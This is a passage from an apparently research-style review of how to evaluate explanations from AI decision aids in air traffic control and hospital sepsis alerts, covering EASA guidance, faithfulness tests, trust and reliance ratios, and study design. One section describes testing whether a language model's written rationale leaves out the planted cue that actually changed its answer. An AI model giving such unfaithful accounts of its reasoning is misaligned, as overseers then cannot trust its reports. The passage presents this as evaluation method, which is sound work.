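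EASA defines an explanation as relevant if the person who receives it can use it to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate. This definition is practical because an evaluator can observe whether the person can do this. EASA suggests six kinds of content that might help. For the adviser, these would be the goal of the clearance, the assumptions and context behind the system's training, its reasoning steps, the traffic and weather it considered, any trade-off between safety and cost, and the sources of its data.

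No controller could read all six in busy traffic, so the designer has to choose. For example, a display in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* circles the relevant aircraft in colour, draws the software's plan for the flight as lines on the radar picture, and lists current and recent clearances in a corner. From this picture, the controller can see what information the software used and what it plans to do, but not why it chose that plan over another.

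EASA distinguishes explanations given before, during and after a decision. For example, the crew should know before a system lowers the aircraft's undercarriage, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft flies. In a time-critical situation, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation and would provide it afterwards. Users can also rely on what they learned about the system in training, which EASA calls latent explainability. A controller who knows that the system tends to suggest turns rather than climbs may not need a reminder during a conflict.

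EASA's treatment of trust is less convincing. It lets the level of detail depend on how much users trust the system, since trusting users may accept less, and it lists reinforcing trust as one purpose of explaining an action afterwards. But the controllers who trust the system most may also be the most likely to follow it into an error, and a less detailed explanation gives them less chance to notice. EASA points out that an explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase trust. Controllers need such warnings more than any other explanation, so evaluators should not count a rise in trust as a success in itself.

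For the clarity, relevance, detail, customisation and timing of explanations, EASA describes an anticipated means of compliance, which is a way to show that a system meets the objective. It gives none for validity (EXP-17). *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital twin (a detailed simulation) of UK airspace, describes one possible approach. The twin's developers want to show that AI agents acting as controllers can explain their plans accurately. They would convert the plans into the flight strips that controllers use and have people assess them, as instructors assess a trainee's planning.

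An instructor can tell whether a plan is sensible, but that is closer to judging plausibility than faithfulness. An advantage of plans over reasons is that an evaluator can check them by letting the simulation run and seeing whether the agent issues the clearances it displayed. If the traffic develops as expected but the agent does something else, the explanation was invalid, even if the plan looked sensible.

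### From Level 1A to Level 3B

How much explanation a system needs depends on how much authority it has. EASA reasons that as a system takes over more decisions, its users become less aware of the logic behind them.

At Level 1A, AI improves the information users already work with, for example by analysing climb profiles for an existing conflict-checking tool. Users' work stays the same, so EASA considers the existing rules for interface design sufficient. At Level 1B, AI helps users decide, for example by proposing a diversion airport, and users need an explanation to judge the proposal. At Level 2A, the system carries out a predefined part of the job and reports back. At Level 2B, it shares a goal with the user and adjusts the division of work as they go, like a virtual co-pilot that a pilot can negotiate with. At Level 3A, it operates independently, and the person supervising it, who might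 be overseeing several drones, needs enough information to know when to override it. Level 3B has no end user, so nobody receives an explanation during operation.

EASA lists conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A. The adviser discussed here might belong one step lower, because it only proposes clearances and the controller issues them. If it sent routine clearances to crews itself, it would be at Level 2A, and the controller would also need to know what it had just done.

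EASA bases the Level 1A exemption on the assumption that better information leaves the job unchanged, but this assumption is not always safe. A conflict-checking tool that wrongly shows a climb as clear can mislead a controller as badly as a wrong proposal. In a hospital, a sepsis score that triggers an alert changes what the nurse does next, so EASA's reasoning would call for an explanation, even though the hospital might class the score as information only and leave it unexplained.

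EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of this guidance for comment in June. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, summarises operational explainability as giving the right information, at the right level of detail, at the right moment. These match the criteria of relevance, detail and timing in Issue 02. The main addition the post describes is oversight for Level 3, either by a remote person who intervenes when the system raises an alert or by a separate system built to emulate a watchful human. The criterion for detail would need to change, because a controller who has been watching the traffic can manage with a keyword, but someone called in by an alert must first learn the whole situation.

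In November 2025, EASA published a separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, which would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. The drone-regulation site 120mAGL reports in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* that the proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems that could fail catastrophically. The proposal places operational explainability under human-centred design, alongside shared situational awareness and error management. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the standard more loosely, as a level of explanation "fit for the safety and operational context".

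### Where the two domains differ

Time is the most obvious difference, since a nurse may have minutes to read an explanation and a controller only seconds. This probably explains why EASA has an objective for the timing of explanations, while healthcare researchers have paid timing less attention. Only 12 of the 82 studies measured how quickly users could do the task. Seven considered whether the explanation suited the situation where people would use it, and only one of those included specific questions about how it fitted into their workflow. Hospitals could usefully adopt EASA's objective, since clinicians in those studies said that time pressure affected whether they wanted an explanation.

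Reversibility determines which error an explanation should help to prevent. A controller can correct an unnecessary turn within a minute, though the aircraft burns some extra fuel. A nurse who examines a patient because of a false alert loses a few minutes, and a doctor can stop antibiotics once tests rule out sepsis, although the patient may have had side effects. In both fields, the error nobody can undo is failing to act on a real danger. The needs statement for the sepsis alert therefore set a condition on true alerts as well as false ones.

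Responsibility is currently clearer in air traffic control than in medicine. The controller issues the clearance and answers for it. Under a separate objective, EXP-09, EASA wants the system to record enough data to reconstruct what it did and how the user interacted with it, so the live display can stay brief. In medicine, several people may act on one alert. Clinicians in one of the reviewed studies were "concerned with liability and responsibility" if they followed a model and the patient came to harm. They may want an explanation they can cite later, which would push designers to favour completeness over speed. Aviation could face the same problem as automation advances, and EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific authorities still lists responsibility for the decisions of highly automated systems among the questions for regulators to ask.

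Healthcare and aviation differ most in whether evaluators can find out what the right answer was. Radar data show exactly how close two aircraft came. If the controller turned one of them, an evaluator can rerun the traffic in a simulator without the turn and see whether there would have been a conflict. A patient's treatment can't be rerun this way. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, it may remain unclear whether the patient had sepsis, and clinicians can disagree about the diagnosis even with the full record. A hospital therefore needs a panel of experts to decide which alerts were correct before it can score anyone's response to them.

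In aviation, a simulator can show that a conflict was real, but several clearances might have resolved it safely, and controllers will differ over which was best. Evaluators should not count it as an error when a controller rejects the turn the adviser suggested and issues an equally safe climb.

### Rail, shipping, nuclear power and process control

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call for tests of their framework in industrial settings, and EASA wrote its objectives for aviation. The case for using the framework or the objectives elsewhere depends on how similar the work is.

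Clarity, validity, EASA's version of relevance and warnings outside operating limits should transfer to all four industries, because each criterion follows from a person having to judge a machine's output, whatever the machine controls. Timing also matters in all four, but the right timing depends on the task. A train driver who needs a kilometre to stop has no time to read why a system advises braking, whereas a dispatcher rescheduling trains around a fault may have several minutes. On a large ship, which is slow to turn, the officer on watch needs the reason well before the manoeuvre.

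A relevant explanation has to draw its content from the industry where it is used. In many encounters at sea, international rules determine which of two vessels gives way, so an explanation for a change of course can name the rule and the other vessel. Nuclear operators work from written procedures and may need to see which instrument readings led the system to recommend a particular one. In both cases, the user can check the reason against an agreed text. A ward nurse checking for sepsis often has no such text, because many combinations of signs can point to it.

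Letting users customise explanations may be a mistake in a nuclear control room, where the crew works as a team. If each member chose a different level of detail, they could discuss the same event from different accounts of it. A shared display with a fixed level of detail seems safer, even if it suits some of them less well. For similar reasons, an evaluator should test the crew together, although most of the properties in the healthcare framework describe one person's experience. The exception measures how far users agree with one another, and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues added it because hospitals want consistent care.

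Neither list directly addresses a problem in chemical plants and other process industries, where one fault can set off dozens of alarms within a few minutes. A separate explanation for each alarm would overwhelm the operator and could make the situation worse, even if every explanation were clear, valid and prompt. Evaluators would have to judge relevance for the whole group of alarms, by checking whether the operator can identify the fault that started them.

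### Turning "timely" and "relevant" into tests

Like a needs statement, a criterion such as "timely" has to be specific enough for an explanation to fail it. Evaluators need to set the thresholds before a summative evaluation, which tests the finished design against criteria fixed in advance. Those below are illustrations, and pilot tests would help an organisation choose its own. For the sepsis alert, "timely" might become:

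> The explanation appears on the same screen as the alert, within two seconds of the nurse opening it, and gives the time of every measurement. During a simulated shift, nurses decide what to do within two minutes for at least 90% of alerts. On average, they take no more than 20 seconds longer than nurses who see only the score.

The comparison with nurses who see only the score shows how much time the explanation itself costs. Without it, a slow result could just mean that the patients were difficult. For "relevant", the hospital can use EASA's definition and test whether nurses can judge if the alert is appropriate:

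Nurses respond to past alerts that a panel of clinicians classified as true or false. The false alerts came from a wrong measurement, orders that staff had already placed, or a condition already on record. The explanation meets the criterion if nurses who see it dismiss at least 20 percentage points more of the false alerts than nurses who see only the score, and at most one percentage point more of the true alerts.

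The two margins involve a trade-off. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are true and 400 are false for one of the three listed reasons. An explanation that only just met the criterion would prevent 80 unnecessary examinations but cause nurses to dismiss two more patients with sepsis. Clinicians should decide whether that is acceptable before they see the results, and they may well conclude that even one percentage point is too much.

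Strict margins also require large samples. If nurses normally dismiss 5% of true alerts, the standard formula requires nearly 6,000 judgements of true alerts in each group to show that the explanation raises this rate by less than one percentage point (at 80% power and a one-sided 5% significance level). Few hospitals could collect that many. A realistic plan might accept a wider margin in the simulation and then introduce the display on a few wards where senior staff review every dismissed alert.

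For the conflict-resolution adviser, the time remaining before the aircraft come too close determines what "timely" means:

> When at least three minutes remain, the display shows the reason with the proposed clearance. In a simulation at peak traffic, controllers can name the conflicting aircraft and the reason for the manoeuvre after looking at the display for five seconds. When less than three minutes remain, the display shows only the clearance and the conflicting aircraft, and the system stores the full reason for later review. Controllers respond to the rest of their traffic as quickly as they do without explanations.

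The last requirement is there because a controller could read the explanation quickly and still miss a call from another aircraft. A test that measured only the response to the conflict would overlook this. The criterion for "relevant" again depends on proposals that the evaluators know to be faulty:

> Evaluators mix faulty proposals with sound ones. One faulty proposal turns an aircraft towards a storm missing from the adviser's data, and another calls for a climb that the aircraft is too heavy to make. Controllers who see the explanation should reject or correct at least 90% of the faulty proposals, and a higher share than controllers who see only the clearance. They should also handle the conflicts behind the sound proposals at least as safely as controllers without the explanation, whether they accept the proposed clearance or issue another.

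A list of conflicting aircraft would probably fail this test because it omits weather and weight. A display showing which factors the adviser had considered, and the rate of climb it had assumed, would give the controller a chance to catch both faults. Designers would learn from the test what to add, which a questionnaire asking whether the explanation felt relevant would not show them.

Neither criterion establishes validity, so the evaluators should test it first, which they can do without using the controllers' time. If the adviser's explanation for recommending a turn is that a third aircraft blocks the climb, the evaluators can remove that aircraft in the simulator and run the case again. If the adviser still rejects the climb, the third aircraft was not the whole reason, and the designers need to find out what the explanation left out.

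## How can understanding, reliance, workload and trust be measured?

One example of a deletion test is removing an aircraft from the simulator to see whether the adviser changes its proposal. Evaluators can and should run such tests on most explanations before any professional sees them, because nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it.

### Tests that need no users

In a deletion test, the evaluator changes the inputs listed as important in the explanation and checks whether the output changes too. Suppose a display attributes a sepsis score of 70% to fast breathing, a fast pulse and low albumin. The evaluator replaces these three values with typical ones and runs the model again. If the score drops to 25%, and replacing three other randomly chosen measurements barely changes it, the explanation passes. If the score stays near 70%, it depended on something else,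 such as an order for antibiotics.

In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, Stumpf, Teso and Daly suggest checking whether an explanation is comprehensive and sufficient. A comprehensive explanation contains all the critical influences on the output, so removing those influences should change it. A sufficient explanation contains enough to produce the output, so blanking out everything else should leave it the same.

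Deletion tests can mislead when two measurements, such as pulse and temperature, carry much the same information. Removing either one may barely change the model's output even though the model uses both. Replacing values can also create a patient unlike any in the training data, for whom the model may produce odd output. Evaluators can reduce both problems by changing related measurements together and taking the new values from real patients.

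A stability test checks whether similar cases get similar explanations. If a patient's pulse rises from 112 to 113 and the main reason for the alert switches from breathing to albumin, a nurse can't learn much from either reason. The evaluator needs measures of how similar two patients are and how similar two explanations are, and Stumpf and colleagues note that people may have to help define them. A display that gave the same three reasons for every patient would be perfectly stable, so stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness.

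Written rationales from language models are harder to test. If the model is explaining another system's score, the evaluator can change the signs the rationale cites and rerun that system. If the model is explaining its own answer, the evaluator can plant a cue, such as an antibiotic order in a patient's record, and run the model many times with and without it, changing nothing else. If the order usually changes the answer from "low risk" to "high risk" but the rationale never mentions it, the rationale has left out what changed the answer. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only the cues the evaluator thought to plant.

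At the seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI proposed a different standard, which treats an explanation as an argument for the conclusion that need not describe how the model reached it. The model writes the argument, and the developers then query it to check that its answers agree with each fact and step. Such an argument could help a doctor judge whether a patient has sepsis. But a model's answers could agree with every step even if it raised the alert because of the antibiotics, so this check can't replace the planted-cue test.

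These tests should come first because a study with users may not reveal that an explanation is false. According to research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar argue in *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data* that researchers should assess faithfulness independently of what users think, even for models simple enough to read.

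### Understanding

Asking people whether they understand a system is the easiest way to measure understanding, but their answers are unreliable. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) points out that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring both self-reported and observed understanding, because users who are wrongly confident that they know how a system works may overuse it.

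Evaluators can test understanding through forward simulation, in which users predict the model's output. A nurse might predict from a patient's record whether the score will cross the threshold, or how it would change if the pulse fell. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends also collecting a confidence rating and a reason for each prediction. The results can be misleading if the cases are too easy, because a nurse who knows nothing about the model can predict a high score for a patient who looks septic. Evaluators need cases where the model and a clinician would disagree, such as a patient with a fast pulse after surgery.

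Another way is to plant errors and see who finds them, which *Measures for explainable AI* calls a glitch detector task. The errors can be in the output, the explanation or both. For example, a correct alert might cite a temperature from the previous week. But people who know there are errors to find will probably search harder than they would on a normal shift. They may also explain an error away to protect a mistaken but simpler idea of how the system works.

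Stumpf and colleagues suggest using the situation awareness global assessment technique with controllers. The evaluator freezes a simulation, hides the screens and asks questions. Questions about the conflict-resolution adviser could cover what it has just proposed, why, and what it will do next. However, the pauses interrupt the work, and the questions partly test memory, even though a controller who can glance at an aircraft's altitude doesn't need to remember it.

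Good understanding and good performance don't always go together. *Measures for explainable AI* cites a study in which people ran a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited and sometimes wrong. In another study, people who made better diagrams of a system did not predict its behaviour better. The paper therefore recommends using more than one method, and describes 10 to 12 representative participants as enough. In safety-critical work, an operator with a wrong idea of the system may perform well until something unusual happens, so evaluators should include unusual cases in tests of both understanding and performance.

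### Time, workload and attention

Software can log how long each decision takes, but a fast decision may mean that the explanation was clear or that the user stopped checking. Evaluators should therefore compare times separately for right and wrong advice, because an average over both would hide any difference between them. A useful explanation might save time when the advice is right and add time when it is wrong, because the user has found something to investigate.

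The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 20 covered mental effort in some form. But a single rating at the end of a session combines long quiet periods with the few busy minutes when an explanation is most likely to distract a controller. A low rating can also mean that people accepted every proposal, which takes little effort.

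Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and software uses the pattern to estimate mental workload from moment to moment. This could reveal a short burst of high workload, but blinking, talking and moving the head also produce electrical signals, and the software usually needs calibrating for each person. EEG also can't easily distinguish the effort of checking a proposal carefully from the effort of puzzling over a confusing display.

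Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. It is most informative when it shows that people didn't look at the explanation. If nurses never glance at it, it can't be the reason their decisions improved. A long look is harder to interpret, because it could reflect interest, confusion or text that is hard to read. EEG and eye tracking are therefore more useful for explaining a change in people's decisions than for showing that the change was an improvement.

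### Trust and satisfaction

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed a widely known scale for satisfaction with explanations (*Metrics for Explainable AI*, 2018). In the version in *Measures for explainable AI*, users rate their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover, for example, whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for the user's goals.

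The evidence for the scale is thin, given its popularity. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers to judge whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers, then used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.8 points and the bad ones 30.0, a large difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

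The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some incorrect statements. The comparison shows that people can recognise a poor explanation, but it doesn't show that they would give a low score on the scale to a fluent, detailed explanation that is false. *Measures for explainable AI* itself warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed.

A different problem with the trust scale in the same article is that misplaced trust raises the score. One item about the tool is "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Nurses who strongly agreed with this about a sepsis alert would score higher on trust, but they would be badly mistaken, since most such alerts are false.

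The most common trust questionnaire in AI research dates from 2000 and was designed for automation. It has seven statements about trust and five about distrust, and many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all twelve. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested it with 1,485 people who watched and rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. They found that trust and distrust were separate factors, so a single average is misleading. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also objects to combining them. For example, an air traffic controller might trust an AI adviser in light traffic but distrust it near storms, and an average would make this sensible view look like indifference.

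Many researchers write their own trust questionnaires instead of using existing ones. Scharowski and colleagues object that few people check whether the new questionnaires measure what they are supposed to, and that most appear in only one study, so nobody can compare the results. Even small changes to an existing questionnaire can matter. They cite an estimate that researchers reword borrowed questionnaires in more than half of publications, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and they rarely test the new version. The confusion extends beyond trust. At the 2025 seminar, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications.

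A hospital would do better to use a tested questionnaire unchanged, report trust and distrust separately, and add its own questions only for topics the questionnaire doesn't cover. It would also need to observe what people do, because even a perfect measure of trust would be a poor substitute for that.

Trust is an attitude to a system as a whole, while reliance is what someone does in a particular case. A nurse who distrusts the sepsis software may still follow it because hospital policy requires a response to every alert, and a doctor who trusts it may reject a score based on a mistyped temperature. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more willingness to rely on an AI system followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so their questionnaire answers accounted for 18% of the variation in how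 often they followed it. Following advice more often also doesn't necessarily mean following it at the right times.

### Two ratios for reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Sixteen measured the accuracy of people's final decisions, eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often they changed their minds after seeing its advice. None of these measures alone shows whether people followed the advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

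Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by recording two decisions. The user first answers alone, then sees the advice and answers again. The results give two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of the user's initial errors that the user corrects after receiving right advice.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of the user's initially right answers that the user keeps after receiving wrong advice.

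Both measures range from 0 to 1. A user who always knew when to follow the AI and when not to would score 1 on both, while a user who always followed it would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

The ratios only count cases where the user and the AI initially disagree. When they agree, an observer can't tell whether the user relied on the advice or already held the same view, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out. Excluding these cases is reasonable, but it leaves out dangerous ones where both are wrong. For example, a doctor who has wrongly ruled out sepsis may see a low risk score from the AI and stop looking. Evaluators can partly make up for this by recording users' confidence before and after the advice, because an explanation that makes people surer of a shared mistake is harmful.

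Asking people for a first answer may also change their behaviour, because it makes them think before they see the advice. On a ward, a nurse may go to the patient only because of the alert, and so see the advice before forming a judgement. People might therefore resist wrong advice better in the experiment than at work.

The method is simplest when each answer is either right or wrong. When the advice is a number, evaluators can measure how far people move towards it. If a controller plans a 20-degree turn, the adviser proposes 10 degrees and the controller settles on 12, the controller has moved 80% of the way. The evaluator still has to establish whether the 12-degree turn was safe.

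### The same accuracy with more over-reliance

Suppose doctors judge whether each of 100 patients has sepsis, then see the software's answer and decide again. One group sees only the answer (the AI-only condition), and a second group also sees an explanation. Both groups start with the same mix of right and wrong judgments.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Right in the end, AI-only | Right in the end, with explanations |
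|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and software | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Software only | 20 | 14 | 17 |
| Doctor only | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Accuracy was 80% in both groups, so measuring only accuracy would miss how the explanations changed doctors' reliance on the AI. With explanations, doctors corrected three more of their own errors, which raised relative AI reliance from 70% (14 of 20) to 85% (17 of 20). They also gave up three more right answers, so relative self-reliance fell from 50% (6 of 12) to 25% (3 of 12) and over-reliance grew from six cases to nine.

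Agreement with the software would have been an even more misleading measure. It rose from 88 cases to 94, a rise that a supplier could present as evidence that doctors had accepted the system.

Doctors who followed the software every time would also have been right in 80 cases. The explanations therefore moved the doctors towards automatic agreement without helping them tell good advice from bad. Doctors who always knew which side to believe would have been right in 92 cases, but that may be too much to expect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a fairer benchmark, which is the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's and the AI's predictions. If the only thing known is that the doctor and the software disagree, the most accurate policy is to follow the software, which is right in 20 of the 32 disagreements and 80% of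 all cases. To do better, doctors need some sign of which disagreements they are right about, and a good explanation could provide one.

Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their own errors than people who saw only feature importance. But they were worse at keeping right answers than people who saw no explanation.

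Schemmer and colleagues found a more favourable pattern when 199 people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, while relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which was not a statistically significant change. Average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 both with and without the highlighting, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour. They conclude that the explanations did more than make people follow the AI more often. That may be true, but the figures are also compatible with a fall in self-reliance of about ten percentage points, which would matter a great deal on a ward.

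An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people have not become better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. When advice is right more often than wrong, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise an overall score. Evaluators should therefore always report the ratios for right and wrong advice separately.

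A hospital can also learn little about its own staff from these experiments. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or online workers, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise.

### Weighting errors by harm

The two groups of doctors made the same number of errors, but the errors may not have been equally harmful. If clinicians decide that missing a patient with sepsis is as bad as 20 unnecessary examinations, an unnecessary examination counts as one point and a missed patient as 20. The eight cases where neither side was right are the same in both groups, so they don't affect the comparison.

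First suppose that the 12 patients whom only the doctor judged correctly all had sepsis, and that the 20 whom only the software judged correctly did not. The software had scored the 12 too low, and the doctor had wrongly suspected sepsis in the 20. In the AI-only group, the software led doctors to dismiss six real cases, and they kept six unfounded suspicions, for a total of 126 points (6 × 20 + 6 × 1). With explanations, they missed nine real cases and kept three unfounded suspicions, for a much worse total of 183 points (9 × 20 + 3 × 1).

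If the software's errors are instead all false alarms and the doctors' are all missed cases, the AI-only group again scores 126 points. The group with explanations misses three patients and examines nine unnecessarily, for 69 points. The explanations now prevent almost half of the harm, although the ratios and accuracy are the same as before.

Weighting can also change which policy is best. In the first situation, ignoring the software completely would be the least accurate policy but the safest. Doctors who did this would be right in only 72 cases out of 100, but they would miss none of the 12 patients and score just 20 points.

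A real ward would have a mix of both situations, so evaluators should weight each case by what would have happened to the patient. For the conflict-resolution adviser, accepting a clearance that brings two aircraft too close should count far more than rejecting a sound one and issuing a slightly longer route. As with thresholds, clinicians or controllers should agree on the weights before they see any results. Repeating the calculation with several weights also helps, because a display that looks better at 20 to 1 but worse at 10 to 1 is not a safe choice.

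### When the experts disagree

Weights, right answers and ratings of explanations all depend on expert judgement, and experts often disagree. For example, the clinicians Haas and colleagues interviewed had clear but divided opinions about the Anchors rule. Averaging their ratings would have produced a middling score that reflected the views of few of them.

A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two senior doctors judge the same 100 explanations. Each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 76. If each had accepted 80% at random, they would still have agreed on about 68. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (76 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these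 doctors were only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Disagreement over the right answers matters even more, because it changes the reliance ratios without any change in the doctors' behaviour. In the AI-only group, doctors kept six of their 12 right answers against wrong advice. If a second panel decided that the software had been right about three of those six patients, relative self-reliance would fall from 50% to 33% (3 of 9). Relative AI reliance would fall from 70% to 61% (14 of 23), because those three cases would now count as rejections of right advice.

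Panel members should therefore judge the cases separately before discussing them. They should not see the software's answer, because it could sway them as easily as it sways the participants. The evaluators can report the ratios with and without the disputed cases. If an explanation looks helpful only when the disputed cases are counted one way, the hospital needs more cases with clear answers before it can tell whether the explanation works.

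## How should a study with professionals be designed?

To find out whether an explanation helps, evaluators have to compare people who see it with similar people who see everything except the explanation. In a study of the sepsis alert, one group of nurses would see the score with its reasons, and a second group would see only the score. A third group would work without the software, so that evaluators could also measure its overall effect.

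### Unaided, AI-only and explained

Medical studies often leave out the AI-only group. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, found that most earlier studies had a comparison group, commonly the same clinicians working without AI. That comparison can show that a system is useful, but not whether its explanations contribute to its usefulness.

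An experiment with 86 intensive care doctors shows how misleading this can be. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked the doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. In each experimental condition, the doctors saw the patient's data, either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, an AI system's suggested doses, or those suggestions with the five patient features that best explained them.

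The explained suggestions shifted fluid doses by an average of 85 ml an hour compared with the unaided condition, which was statistically significant. The suggestions without explanations shifted doses by 90 ml an hour, so the explanations had added no influence. Without that condition, researchers might have concluded that explanations change what doctors prescribe. The condition with other doctors' doses tested whether any extra information would have had the same effect. It shifted doses by 70 ml an hour, which was not significant.

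In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) showed 38 doctors four kinds of explanation with every AI recommendation. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. This is encouraging, but the study had no condition in which doctors saw the recommendations alone, and they might have stopped just as many without explanations.

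The unaided group matters too, because professionals can do better with an explanation than with the AI's output alone and still do worse than with no AI. Evaluators who can't recruit a third group can ask every participant for a first answer before showing the AI's output, as they would to calculate the two reliance ratios.

### Placebo explanations

People may also respond to an explanation just because it is there. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even a meaningless one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) notes that very few XAI studies include a placebo explanation, which looks like a real one but tells the reader nothing useful.

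*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test, because almost any explanation will please users more than none. In the study, players solved chess puzzles. When a player made a wrong move, the software recommended a better one with no explanation, with a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", or with a useful reason such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The players already knew that the software recommended the best move, so the placebo gave them no new information.

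*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included a placebo condition in a test on forecasts of household energy use, with language models standing in for human readers. The real explanations raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, and the placebo condition showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not from its content. This result is a reason to run the same test with professionals, but it is not evidence about them.

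With a placebo group, evaluators can separate three effects. The figures here are invented:

| Condition | Nurses' right decisions | Gain over the row above | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 70% | | |
| AI-only | 78% | 8 points | The score |
| Placebo explanation | 80% | 2 points | Having something to read |
| Real explanation | 81% | 1 point | What the explanation contains |

A supplier who compared only the top and bottom rows could credit explainable AI with 11 points, although the explanation's content contributed just one point.

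A good placebo is hard to write. Nurses would recognize "The patient's data indicate a raised risk" as empty after two or three alerts. An explanation taken from another patient would be worse, because a nurse who reads "breathing rate 30" beside a patient breathing at 16 will conclude that the software is broken. For the sepsis alert, a better placebo might list the three most recent measurements in the same layout that the real explanation uses for the three most influential ones. Everything on the display would be true, and any difference between the groups would come from how the software chose the measurements. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes a similar approach for text, in which researchers highlighted words at random. Placebos belong in simulations, since a hospital could hardly justify showing them to staff who are treating patients.

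A hospital that can run only two groups should use the AI-only group and the group with the real explanation. If it already uses the score and can add a third, that might be a placebo group rather than an unaided one, because the hospital has already decided to keep the software.

### Choosing the cases

A study must include wrong AI outputs, and they should resemble the errors the system really makes. If every output is right, nobody can over-rely on the AI, and the explanation that gets people to follow it most often will look best.

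A sample of typical cases can miss those errors. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall, but significantly less good in complex cases, where doctors presumably most want help. The researchers therefore chose six complex decisions for an experiment with 228 physicians. A physician who always followed the AI would have chosen the best treatment only 31.8% of the time.

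Borderline errors matter as much as obvious ones. Festor and colleagues defined unsafe recommendations as extreme overdoses or underdoses, and acknowledge that this may overstate how often doctors would stop an unsafe recommendation. In a study of the conflict-resolution adviser, a turn straight towards another aircraft would be too easy to spot. A turn that keeps the aircraft apart only if the wind stays as forecast would better test whether the explanation helps.

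Nagendran and colleagues selected their 24 patients in two ways. Experts picked 12 to cover cases where the AI had agreed with real doctors on both drugs, only one or neither. For the other 12, software sorted 17,083 patients with sepsis into 12 groups, and the researchers took a typical patient from each. Evaluators can copy this mix of deliberately chosen disagreements and ordinary cases. They should also have outside professionals check the answers that the study treats as correct. In a pilot for the simulator study, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels, according to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

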